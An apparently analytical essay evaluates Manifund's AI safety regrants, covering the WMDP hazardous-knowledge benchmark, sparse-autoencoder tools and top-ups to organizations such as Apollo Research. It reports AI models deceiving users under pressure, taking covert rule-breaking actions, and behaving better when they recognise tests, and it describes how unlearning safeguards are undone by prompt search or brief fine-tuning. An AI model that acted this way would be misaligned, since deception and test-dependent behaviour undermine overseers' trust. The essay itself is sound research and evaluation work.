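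Chan received a larger grant from Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, $30,000 for the equivalent of three months' full-time work. Chan had worked as a grantmaker in AI safety and thought that too many people were studying the same few problems. He left his job at the evaluation group now called METR to look for neglected ones, starting with adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on inputs designed to make it fail. He was living on his own money and hoped for retroactive funding, a payment for work already done, if the project went well. The regrantors took on much of the risk by committing the money months before he had results, based on his plan and record.

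By the time Chan reported back, other groups had taken up adversarial training and it no longer looked neglected. He had instead worked on two theoretical questions in interpretability, each leading to a paper. One was whether a mathematical proof about a network's behavior could show how well researchers understand the network, with a shorter or better proof indicating deeper understanding. He and his collaborators found that this worked for very small networks trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Chan doesn't believe that formal proofs will scale to the most advanced models.

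The other paper was about superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Earlier models covered only a single layer, but the new one showed how a network could keep features in superposition across many layers and use them to compute. Chan later became convinced that the model's underlying picture of networks as sparse logical circuits was wrong, because it didn't allow for features inhibiting each other.

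He wrote in his proposal that he would consider the project a failure without at least two literature reviews, a blog post and a toy problem with early results. He later reported two papers and a blog post but no literature reviews. By his own standard he may have failed, though few funders would object to getting papers instead of reviews. He was still choosing between METR, his unfinished PhD and other jobs, and wrote that he was "pretty confused" about what to do.

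Lucy Farnik may not have received a regrant. In *Discovering latent goals (mechanistic interpretability PhD salary)*, she asked for $38,000 to fund six months of research on how language models represent goals. She raised $1,590 from four donations, the largest of which was $1,000 from Anton Makiievskyi, who said he wanted to give the application more visibility. When Austin Chen approved the grant, he wasn't sure whether any of the AI safety regrantors had looked at it. According to the project page, other funders have now covered the project in full.

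Farnik found that goals were too difficult to study and switched to simpler features of language models, as her proposal had said she might. She first studied grammar, then how a network passes intermediate results from one layer to the next, and she continued this work at MATS under Nanda. The University of Bristol's page *Lucy Farnik* describes her PhD project on overseeing AI models through their internal states, and her CV lists an ICML 2025 paper on a new kind of sparse autoencoder that finds small, understandable units of computation. But she already had the PhD place and a government stipend when she applied to Manifund, and the $1,590 she received was about 4% of what she had asked for.

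Glen Taggart received the most of the four. Manifund's record of Nanda's grants shows $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on improving sparse autoencoders, and Taggart's Manifund profile shows that he withdrew all of it. That is about $9,000 to $14,000 a month, compared with $10,000 for Chan and under $3,000 for Heindrich, who had budgeted three months of salary. Taggart's profile describes him as an independent researcher working on anomalies and edge cases in sparse autoencoders. His grant is the hardest of the four to judge because payment records can't show whether his research improved the autoencoders.

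### The "Shallow review" of AI safety

Gavin Leech, co-founder of the consultancy Arb, used his regrant to update a 2023 review in which he and a collaborator had tried to summarize every active AI safety project, with its reasoning, staff, funding and results. They had done that work unpaid and then failed to get retroactive funding. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, he offered donors three versions of the update. For $8,000, the team would spend 80 hours on a basic update, with readers correcting mistakes in the comments. For $13,000, it would check details more carefully and write more analysis. For $17,000, it would also cover academic research and produce a polished report for policymakers.

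Nanda paid for the $8,000 version. He wasn't convinced that much had changed since 2023, and he expected a more expensive edition to contain errors too. According to Richardson, the two regrantors, Nanda and Ryan Kidd, gave $9,000 between them, and other donors on the site gave $12,000. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records another $5,000. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy pointed out on the project page that the review would have qualified for one of his organization's existing calls for proposals, so Leech might have found the money without Manifund.

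The review came out on 29 December 2024, roughly on time. Leech wrote in his final report on Manifund that only one entry had needed notable changes after publication, which he called evidence, "but not strong evidence", that the rest was accurate. The review got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the first edition. Upvotes are a crude measure of readership, though, and an update naturally draws less attention than the original, even if newcomers find it just as helpful. Richardson said he would still have endorsed the grant had he known the result. Nanda was less sure that it had been a particularly good one.

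The team delivered what Nanda had paid for, but never made the policy report because funders advised against it. Leech put the resulting surplus, along with part of a late $10,000 donation, toward a 2025 edition.

Leech himself became a regrantor in 2025. One of his first grants was $10,000 for a researcher trying to train AI models in a way inspired by virtue ethics, a project the usual funders had turned down.

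### Why a later job is weak evidence

Manifund cites several grantees' later jobs as examples of its success, including Joseph Bloom's current one at the UK AI Security Institute. Such jobs are easy to find on employers' websites, but they don't show how much a grant helped, because regrantors look for people who are likely to do well anyway. Suppose regrantors fund twenty researchers, and a few years later seventeen have jobs in AI safety. If sixteen of those would have found work in the field without a grant, a list of all seventeen would look impressive even though the grants made the difference for only one.

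To estimate that difference, someone would have to follow similar applicants who didn't get the money. Manifund's account of its best grants doesn't include such a comparison, but Manifund could attempt one because people post their proposals publicly before anyone funds them. The comparison would be imperfect, since regrantors presumably turn down weaker candidates more often.

The regrantors' reasons for giving show how strong the selection is. Becker called Long one of the world's top experts on AI consciousness. Hubinger backed Chan partly because of his solid track record, and endorsements from Hubinger and Nanda influenced Abramovitch. Heindrich had already published related work after training with Nanda. Leech had a company and a well-received first edition. Manifund itself later chose Leech as a regrantor, so that position isn't independent evidence that its earlier choice was good.

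Chan's case shows how misleading a list of jobs can be. He left METR to do independent research and afterwards considered going back, among other options. If he had returned, a count of career outcomes would have included his grant as a success, even though he was back at the same organization. The grant gave him a few months to work on his own ideas, and the two papers are a much better measure of that.

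A career outcome is stronger evidence of a grant's effect when the grantee has said beforehand what they would do without the money, especially if they would have left the field. Long said he would give more interviews and keep applying for jobs and funding. He had no plans to leave AI safety, so the grant didn't keep him in it. Becker was paying him to spend less time on his career for five weeks, which at most changed what he worked on and perhaps brought Eleos forward.

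## Research output and its use by others

A paper or a tool is easier to judge than a career, because anyone can inspect it. Uptake is harder to establish.

Some evidence that others used a project's output is much stronger than the rest. Citations are easy to count, but many are passing mentions, and papers criticizing a method also cite it. Download figures include automated downloads and people who tried a tool once. Use by an AI company or a government institute is stronger evidence because these organizations could build their own tools, though they rarely explain how much they rely on someone else's. The best evidence is later work that builds on the output, because it shows that people outside the project spent their own time on it. Even that is weaker if those people supervised the grantee or helped fund the project.

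Manifund's list of its best grants includes a benchmark that cost $190,000 and two interpretability tools that began with much smaller grants. Other people have used all three enough for that use to be examined closely.

### The WMDP benchmark

In January 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 to a project led by Alex Pan, a PhD student at Berkeley, and Nat Li, a third-year undergraduate there. According to the project page, Manifund's *removing hazardous knowledge from ais*, the money would pay consultants and contractors to write questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Hendrycks had recommended $280,000, but Rachel Weinberg reduced the grant because only $190,000 remained in the fund for regrantors. Hendrycks disclosed that he would advise the project, and argued that the timing was right because the White House had just asked NIST, the US standards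 agency, to help develop standards for powerful AI models.

The project had to work around the fact that a direct test of whether a model can help build a weapon needs questions and answers that would themselves help someone build one. AI companies therefore kept their tests private, which left outside researchers with no common way to measure the danger or check whether a safeguard reduced it.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, solved this by testing for related knowledge instead. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts worked out the stages an attacker would go through, then wrote multiple-choice questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous parts, is close to them or is one component of them. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The team threw out any that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more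 experts examine each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on export controls. The Center for AI Safety's website summary of the benchmark describes a consortium of more than twenty universities, consultants and companies.

Li and colleagues reported 4,157 questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop, so the regrant could have covered most of that. Their paper appeared only about two months after the date Manifund gives for the grant, which suggests that the work was already well under way. Researchers now use a smaller version. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) lists 3,668 questions, with 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry.

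A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a high score is harder to interpret because a model can know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, which is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones of the same kind. It doesn't show how well either set measures a model's ability to help with a real attack.

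The team also wanted a way to lower the score. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. Their method, called CUT, compares a model's internal activity when a prompt tells it that it is a novice in some field with its activity when the prompt calls it an expert. It then trains the model to minimize

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term is small when the model's activity on hazardous text has moved in the novice's direction. The second is small when its activity on ordinary text has stayed the same, and α sets the balance between the two. Li and colleagues tried this on two open models, where guessing would score 25%:

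| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

After unlearning, both models scored close to chance on the hazardous questions and lost little performance overall, but the losses were concentrated in neighboring subjects. Zephyr lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and defenders also need. The team didn't try unlearning chemistry because it wasn't sure the benefit would justify the damage.

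Li and colleagues also attacked the larger model with software that searches for prompts that break a model's defenses. The software got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. They tested only one question from each of the two fields, so the result is promising but preliminary.

### Who uses WMDP, and what for

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest outside support for Manifund's view of WMDP. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, they call WMDP the most popular benchmark for the methods they reviewed. Of the twelve unlearning methods they list, seven have results on WMDP, four on a benchmark called TOFU and three on another called MUSE. One of the seven is RMU, a close relative of CUT that pushes the model's activity in a random direction. Later papers credit RMU to the WMDP team,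 so its use of WMDP isn't independent evidence.

WMDP has a practical advantage over TOFU and MUSE, which require first training a model on the material it is supposed to forget. Fan and colleagues found that this step alone substantially damages the model's ability to follow instructions. WMDP doesn't require this step because, as *ICCU* (2026) also points out, models have already learned the knowledge from their ordinary training data.

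Rival benchmarks to WMDP are still in use. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) both report results on WMDP and on MUSE, which tests whether a model has forgotten text from the Harry Potter books and BBC News. Someone who wants a model to forget private or copyrighted text has little reason to use WMDP, whose questions are about weapons. Manifund's claim that WMDP is the standard benchmark "for hazardous knowledge in the unlearning subfield" holds up well, though WMDP isn't the standard for unlearning as a whole.

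Researchers have also used WMDP in ways the grant proposal didn't mention. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI and AISI tested whether a model would be safer if it never learned hazardous material. They drew up a list of warning terms from 24,453 documents that the WMDP project had collected for unlearning biology. They then used the list to filter the training data for new models with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested those models on WMDP's biology questions. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards.

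This is the strongest kind of uptake, because neither organization was part of the original consortium and the experiment used WMDP both to build the safeguard and to test it. A weaker example is Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-to-run version in a collection hosted under the UK government's account. It makes the benchmark easy to run but doesn't show how many people run it. The collection later received $19,703 from Neel Nanda's regranting budget.

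### What critics have found

Most of the criticism concerns whether a model with a low score has lost the dangerous knowledge or has just become bad at answering questions. *Position*, a 2024 paper, had already argued that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress. Fan and colleagues showed the problem in detail by asking models the WMDP biology questions without answer choices.

In a comparison of RMU with NPO, a method that trains a model away from its original answers, the two looked equally successful on multiple choice, scoring 27% and 28%. When answering freely, the original model gave the correct fact about 70% of the time, the RMU model 16% and the NPO model 2%. NPO scored better on this test, but its model had largely stopped producing sensible text, and in one example it kept repeating the same meaningless string. It also scored 46% on general knowledge, against 60% for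 the RMU model.

O'Brien and colleagues found that models could correctly answer 405 biology questions, nearly a third of the total, from the answer choices alone. A model with no knowledge of the subject could therefore score above the 25% expected from guessing on the full set. The researchers made a harder subset that leaves those questions out.

The texts that come with WMDP have also caused trouble. Researchers use one collection of documents to represent what a model should forget and another for what it should keep. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that these were hard to use, especially in biology. It attributes this to the many irrelevant differences between the collections, which let a method learn to tell them apart without removing the knowledge that WMDP's questions test. The team wrote new texts and kept the questions.

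The claim that unlearning survives an attack has held up worst. Fan and colleagues trained unlearned models for 100 steps on material the models were supposed to have forgotten, and some of the knowledge came back. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that anyone who can modify a model can consistently undo the existing defenses within several hundred steps. RMU is therefore weak protection for a model that anyone can download. It still had the best balance of forgetting and retained ability in Fan and colleagues' comparison, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it as the baseline to improve on.

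These critics have mostly repaired WMDP rather than abandoned it, but not all newer papers account for their criticism. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes accuracy on WMDP as showing whether a model "has truly forgotten the sensitive knowledge", the interpretation that Fan and colleagues warned against.

Nearly all of these experiments use open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, far smaller than the systems that worry governments most. The benchmark clearly changed how researchers study hazardous knowledge, but it is much less clear that it made any widely used AI system safer. That is still an impressive result for $190,000. The researchers never posted an update on the project page, so one of the program's most widely used outputs counts as unreported there. Li writes on his website that he now evaluates the risks of frontier models.

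### What a sparse autoencoder does

The second case began with two separate grants to people who were not yet working on sparse autoencoders, the technique that made their tools popular. Heindrich and Taggart also studied this technique.

At each step of its work, a model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers like because it is cheap to study, uses 768 of them. Single numbers are hard to interpret, because the model holds many concepts in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list as a combination of features drawn from a far longer menu, often tens of thousands. In its basic form it computes

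f = ReLU(Wx + b)
x̂ = Vf + c

where x is the model's list of numbers, f gives the strength of each feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. ReLU sets every negative value to zero, which switches most features off. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f

The first part penalizes mistakes in the copy, and the second penalizes the use of many features at once. For a sentence about a football match in Glasgow, a good autoencoder might switch on one feature for Scotland, one for sport and a few others, and leave the remaining thousands at zero. If λ is too low, too many features switch on for anyone to make sense of them, and if it is too high, the copy leaves out information in the original.

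Joseph Bloom, a former computational biologist, compared the technique to DNA sequencing. He gave examples of features for words beginning with "M" and for phrases associated with northern England and Scotland. He also saw two possible flaws early on. The copy loses information, since a model performs worse when x̂ replaces x. The features also might not be the concepts the model uses, because training favors features that people find easy to read.

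### Joseph Bloom and SAELens

Manifund lists a $25,000 grant from Marcus Abramovitch to Bloom in July 2023. That was about half of the $51,400 in donations listed on Bloom's profile, which consisted of two donations of $25,000 and several small ones.

One grantee had planned to study small models that learn to act in simple grid worlds, hoping to learn how an AI system represents its goals. After four months he had produced two posts, one on these models and one on how a language model stores the spelling of words. In his update on Manifund's *independent researcher* page, he wrote that he couldn't claim to have "moved the needle on alignment or mechanistic interpretability much". His progress had been slow, and other researchers had advanced faster on language models than he had expected.

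Bloom asked his two main funders whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, and they agreed. Nanda, who supervised him at MATS, supported the change. Bloom wrote his own training software, then released it with a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and notes on what had worked. According to Manifund, he used the grant to release SAELens, the library that grew out of this work. Researchers can use it to train an autoencoder on a model or load an existing one without writing the code from scratch. Training is fairly cheap on a model as small as GPT-2 Small. Bloom estimated about $36 for one autoencoder and at least $400 for the dozen that a project might need.

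Manifund also credits the grant with Bloom's work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a large public set of autoencoders for DeepMind's Gemma models. This is doubtful because DeepMind released Gemma Scope in mid-2024, and by early that year Bloom already had six more months of funding from Lightspeed Grants to follow the Manifund money. The regrant probably paid for little of the later work, though it did pay for the change of direction that led to it.

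In 2023, Bloom wrote on his project page that DeepMind had recently interviewed him and decided not to hire him. He now works at AISI, where Manifund says he is the model transparency lead.

### Neuronpedia, from game to infrastructure

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had built Neuronpedia as a game. Players looked at texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 Small and tried to explain what the neuron responded to, and the site scored their explanations. Austin Chen gave Lin $2,500 for the working demo, which Chen thought would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 to commission. He liked the design and Lin's record of building popular apps, but wasn't sure the game would spread and was even less sure it would help AI safety. When Anton Makiievskyi asked why AI couldn't write the explanations, Lin replied that it already did, but not very well.

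Lin soon got another $25,000 from Emergent Ventures, a grant program. By the time he gave up on the game, players and software had produced about 20,000 explanations, and he had started working with Bloom. Uploading Bloom's autoencoders added about 295,000 pages, one for each feature.

The new version of Neuronpedia let researchers look up a feature, see the passages that activated it most strongly, read an automatically generated explanation, and test that explanation by typing in new text. Without the site, each research group would have had to generate and host those pages itself. Neuronpedia later hosted the public demonstration of Gemma Scope, which let people explore DeepMind's autoencoders without running any code.

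In *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a Manifund project page, Lin asked for $250,000 to run this version for a year. His earlier grants had run out on 9 February 2024, and he was paying for the site himself while working more than 70 hours a week. The transactions on his Manifund profile show no donation beyond Chen's original $2,500. The regranting program therefore paid for the game, but Lin had to find the first funding for the research tool elsewhere.

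Lin confirmed in an update that Neuronpedia later received funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund also lists OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and SFF among the later funders, and says that DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia. When Lin closed the project's page in 2025, he thanked Manifund's staff as its first donors. Chen replied that it was one of his "most prescient" grants. Going by his original reasons for the grant, Chen was right about Lin but had little idea what Lin would build.

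The figures from 2023 and 2024 measure how much the site contained rather than how many researchers relied on it, since software produced most of the pages. DeepMind's use of the site is better evidence of reliance by researchers, but not fully independent, because Nanda, Bloom's former supervisor, works there. Nanda also gave $6,800 from his regranting budget to SAELens and related projects, and $13,000 to TransformerLens, another interpretability library that Bloom had helped maintain.

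### Popular tools for a disputed technique

In 2025 many researchers became less hopeful about sparse autoencoders. Nanda's own team at DeepMind found that linear probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. DeepMind's result and Heindrich's similar one support the worries Bloom had described when he took up the subject.

DeepMind's test results weaken the case for autoencoders as a safety tool more than the case for SAELens and Neuronpedia. The tests mostly involved finding things for which researchers had labeled examples, which probes require. Autoencoders can also turn up things that nobody thought to look for. If autoencoders turn out not to be useful for safety, shared tools will have helped researchers learn that sooner by letting them examine hundreds of thousands of features without training anything themselves.

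That is a smaller benefit than Manifund's account suggests. The grants, at $2,500 and $51,400, were cheap for what followed. But wide use shows only that interpretability researchers wanted these tools, not that the research made AI systems safer, and by 2025 some of the tools' best-informed users doubted that autoencoders would. Neuronpedia may be better placed than the library, since Lin has already replaced its main subject once, and a site for exploring the inside of models could do without autoencoders more easily than a library for training them.

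## Grants to organizations that already had larger funders

Some of the program's largest regrants went to organizations that had already received millions of dollars from foundations. Johnny Lin, by contrast, had no other funder when Austin Chen paid him $2,500 for Neuronpedia. In an aside to Richardson's review of past regrants, Chen used the word "top-up", which means money added to an organization whose main support comes from others. He wanted regrants to work like early bets on undervalued startups, but some looked more like small investments made after the big investors had already joined.

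When an organization already had a larger funder, its later success is weak evidence of what a regrant achieved. Suppose a foundation gives a new institute $2 million, a regrantor adds $100,000, and five years later the institute is famous. The institute would have opened without the regrant, hired most of the same people and probably published most of the same papers, even though the regrantor can truthfully claim to have backed it early. The regrant paid for whatever the institute would otherwise have gone without, perhaps one researcher for six months or a slightly larger reserve. Judging the regrant requires knowing what that was, and few organizations keep the records needed to find out.

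Other funders may also respond to a top-up by giving less. In its 2023 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund took the amounts from Lightspeed Grants as a starting point, to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. If a foundation treats a regrant the same way, the regrant saves the foundation money without increasing the organization's total funding.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research is the best-known organization to receive a top-up from the program. It started in London in May 2023 to study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. It planned to test for this by watching how models behave and by examining their inner workings. Its proposal, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, asked Manifund's regrantors for about $600,000 to add three people to a technical staff of six. Each hire would cost $150,000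 to $250,000 a year, including computing, visas and other overheads.

Apollo already had most of its first year's money. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. Apollo told Chen that it also had about $500,000 from SFF and less than $200,000 from others. This funding would cover the existing team for about a year, but not the new posts.

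Chen expected Manifund to fund Apollo but made the case against it, arguing that larger funders would probably give more and that regrantors might do better as the first backers of smaller projects. Apollo replied that nobody else had paid for these three posts. It also thought its popularity had backfired, because several funders had assumed that someone else would fund it. Marcus Abramovitch couldn't see why SFF and Open Philanthropy didn't pay for everything. He guessed that they feared starting another company that would speed up AI, or that they were leaving room for other donors. In the second case, the regrantors would have been paying for something a foundation could easily have covered. Chen later recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over Apollo and Timaeus, in which everyone thought the two organizations were good but nobody wanted to spend their own budget on them.

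Tristan Hume, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, ended the standoff by giving Apollo $200,000, and Evan Hubinger added $100,000 after the two had agreed on the total. Hume wrote that Apollo's founders had published work that significantly helped Anthropic's own research, and that a London office could hire people who would struggle to get American visas. Hubinger thought Apollo's plans were close to the ones he would have written himself, but worried that it might hire too quickly and that a small outside group might not get access to the most advanced models. Abramovitch, who gave much less, thought Apollo was expensive per person, but bet that within two years it would achieve more per dollar than most other grants.

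Manifund puts the three regrantors' total at $335,000, all of it between August and December 2023. The payments on Manifund's record of Apollo's account come to $325,409 by about the end of that year, including a few hundred dollars from small donors. The higher figure probably includes a $10,000 donation that arrived about a year later. Either way, the regrants were about an eighth of the money that can be traced to named funders:

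| Apollo's funding in 2023 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 | 56% |
| SFF, Lightspeed Grants and a related fund, all financed by Jaan Tallinn | $882,500 | 32% |
| Donations through Manifund | $325,409 | 12% |

Counting the other funders Apollo mentioned would lower Manifund's share to at most 11%. At $200,000 per person, the middle of Apollo's range, the donations would pay for three new people for about six and a half months.

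Apollo Research (2024) reported growing from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, with new people usually ready to work on its main projects within two weeks. Hubinger's worry about Apollo hiring too fast seems not to have come true, at least by Apollo's own account. Apollo instead reported that its leaders had spent much of their time raising money, and that some good candidates had taken jobs in industry because it couldn't make firm offers quickly enough. These funding problems are the best evidence that an extra $325,000 was useful in 2023, although Apollo was asking for more donations in the same report.

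Apollo's first year of research had mixed results. For the UK's AI Safety Summit, it built a demonstration of a language model strategically deceiving its users under pressure, which the BBC and Bloomberg covered. Its interpretability team tried to develop a new framework in about nine months, moved to large models too early and got mostly negative results. The team had also kept its work private for six months because it feared helping companies build more capable AI, and found that the lack of outside feedback hurt its work more than it had expected.

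Apollo Research had less trouble getting access to advanced models than Hubinger had feared. According to its *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024 and ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage.

In a 2025 study, Apollo and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a short set of written rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule, in situations unlike those in the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognized tests more often, and models behave better when they think they are being tested, so part of the improvement could disappear outside the laboratory.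 According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), testing current models had become the organization's second priority, behind research into whether future ones will scheme.

Little of this should be credited to the regrants. Open Philanthropy followed its startup grant to Apollo with $2,178,700 for general support, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Apollo among 11 recipients of more than $5 million, for work on monitors that detect scheming. By the time of the OpenAI study, the regrants were two years old and made up a small part of Apollo's total funding.

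Apollo's reports don't show which part of its work the regrants funded. On its Manifund page, Apollo presented its first-year report as an account of the projects the regrants had supported, but didn't identify the three hires. In late 2025 it closed the page "after forgetting about it for a long time" and linked to its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), by then about a year old.

In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Luthien. Apollo Research (2026) announced a first investment round, led by the venture firm 50Y, with more investors than it had room for, but didn't disclose the amount. Manifund claims a tenfold return on the regrants using its own estimate of about $20 million. Its count of around forty Apollo staff is also an estimate.

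The change also meant that a company now owned research begun with donations. Apollo had worked under a nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, and the new company bought the intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Apollo promised to spend the nonprofit side's remaining funds on the same mission, but hadn't yet decided what else would become of it. It reserved board seats for directors independent of both the company and its funders, and gave the first to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Abramovitch had wanted Apollo to stay a nonprofit, though the 2023 proposal had included a plan to become a company within a year.

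### Three regrants that Manifund called poor fits

Richardson's review, which didn't cover Apollo, judged three other regrants to be poor fits for the program. Chen added that he admired some of the recipients and didn't think the money was wasted. He objected because other funders already knew how good these organizations were, so they learned nothing new from a regrant, and because the organizations had other ways to raise money.

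#### Epoch AI's benchmark

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, to pilot a new benchmark. Epoch AI's *Funders* dates the grant to January 2025. By then, Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $13.2 million in less than three years.

Richardson objected that the public proposal gave other funders almost no information to judge it by. He would have preferred smaller grants to more projects, or a second regrantor willing to share the cost. He also wondered whether Epoch's leaders and existing funders had left the pilot unfunded because they thought it less valuable than Epoch's other work. Finally, he worried that the benchmark might do harm. AI companies increasingly train models by rewarding correct answers, and a good benchmark can supply the questions and answers. OpenAI had commissioned Epoch's earlier mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath,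 and had exclusive access to most of it.

In Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, Aschenbrenner acknowledged that Epoch had other funding, but said that none of it was for this benchmark and that benchmarks are expensive to build and run. He argued that credible tests of abilities such as automating AI research would help policymakers prepare. Chen accepted Epoch's secrecy about the benchmark because Epoch didn't want a competitor to publish the idea first. He expected details once the benchmark came out, which Aschenbrenner thought might be in spring or summer.

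A grant for a project that nobody else is funding is less of a top-up than a grant for general expenses. *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI* received a regrant of the second kind, which another regrantor made because Epoch's work in general had impressed them. Still, an institute that had received $4.1 million from one funder the year before could probably have found the money for a pilot if it had wanted one badly enough.

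Chen's approval was still the latest comment on the project page almost two years later. On its list of funders, Epoch calls the project only "Pilot for New Benchmark". Epoch worked with the evaluation group METR on a software-engineering benchmark in 2025, which would suit Aschenbrenner's purpose, but the list doesn't connect that benchmark to the pilot. If the benchmark is out, the fear of being scooped can't justify such a long silence, and if the pilot failed, Epoch could report that in a sentence.

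Epoch openly accepts that many of its projects may speed up AI progress. It describes itself as neutral on whether that progress is good, and promises to disclose who sponsors its research and who gets its data. This doesn't answer Richardson's objection that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, and the second grant may be the first part of the $68 million it had announced. Aschenbrenner's $200,000 can't explain these grants, because Coefficient Giving had been supporting Epoch since 2022.

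#### AI Frontiers

Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to his own Center for AI Safety for a publication that would be more careful than social media and easier to read than academic papers. Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety* lists the planned expenses as an editor, a project manager to recruit outside writers, in-house writers and marketing. The publication launched in spring 2025 as AI Frontiers, with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief. The Center had much larger funders. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5.16 million in support, and SFF recommended $893,000 in 2023.

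Richardson liked the first articles and thought the money was reasonably spent, but he objected to where it came from. Donors who trust Hendrycks to run good projects can give to the Center directly. A regranting budget is meant for donors who trust him to find good work by other people, and this regrant spent their money on the Center's own project.

Hendrycks disputed the inclusion of AI Frontiers, saying that it was only a couple of weeks old and that his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark had similar features and had had more time to show results. He was right that two weeks is far too short to judge a publication, and WMDP does show that a regrantor's own circle can produce something widely used. But Richardson hadn't predicted that AI Frontiers would fail, and he even allowed that the way it was funded might not matter much if it had a big enough effect. Even if its articles were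 good, that wouldn't show that the Center needed a regranting budget to publish them.

#### SaferAI

SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management, received $100,000 from Adam Gleave in February 2025. *Time* magazine had featured its ratings of how well the leading AI companies handle risk. Richardson thought SaferAI's leaders had too little experience to grow as fast as they wanted, a concern he had found in Gleave's own comments and in the group's proposal. He argued that money alone helps a group that also lacks experience and management less than one that lacks only money. He made an exception for paying the executive director, Siméon Campos, who wasn't yet drawing a salary. He also noted that SaferAI had several other funders. SFF's list for 2023 includes $325,800 from Lightspeed Grants for a "Campos Safer AI Project", presumably the same group.

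Gleave stood by the grant and wanted SaferAI to get more funding. He said it was one of very few policy groups to have made progress in the European Union, and the only one he could think of in France. He also said it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. If so, the usual objection to top-ups is much weaker here, because the largest funder in the field would not have filled the gap. Epoch and the Center for AI Safety had no such restriction. Gleave didn't dispute the worry about management, though, and Richardson had little confidence in his own opinion because he didn't know the team.

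Chen noticed that each of the three regrants gave $100,000 or more from a single very busy regrantor to an established, well-funded organization. He didn't want to make this a rule, because a single large bet can be right, an organization with a good record may use an extra dollar better than a new one, and busy people are often busy because they are good at their jobs. These traits would make a poor filter, since Hendrycks's $190,000 regrant for WMDP was also large and came from a single busy regrantor. It differs mainly in that the money went to a project led by two students.

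### When regrantors fund their own work

A regrantor has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain personally from a grant, whatever its merits. Hendrycks is the clearest case, since $440,000 went to two projects that he led or advised. Manifund asks regrantors on its grant form whether they have romantic, professional, financial or family ties to the recipient, or share housing with them. It publishes the answers, so anyone can discount a regrantor's praise accordingly.

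How much to discount a regrantor's judgment of a grantee depends on the relationship between them. Hubinger disclosed that he had mentored Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive. Mentoring someone for months is a good way to find out whether they can run a research group, and Hubinger had little to gain if Apollo did well. Choosing grantees this way favors people who already know a regrantor, which is more a problem of fairness than of self-interest.

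Hendrycks's case was different because he led the organization that received the money. He surely knew more about the Center's plans than any outsider, which may have helped him judge whether they would work, but it can't have helped him judge whether they deserved the $250,000 more than someone else's plans did. Other funders also learned nothing useful from the grant, since they could already assume that the Center's director believed in its projects.

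Richardson proposed extra skepticism, not a ban, when regrantors support projects they are involved in. That seems about right, since a ban broad enough to cover advisers would have blocked the WMDP grant. A better safeguard would be to require a second regrantor with no ties to the project to contribute a meaningful share of the funding. This would help less if the second regrantor simply trusted the first, as Weinberg and Kidd apparently trusted Hubinger on Timaeus.

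### Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure

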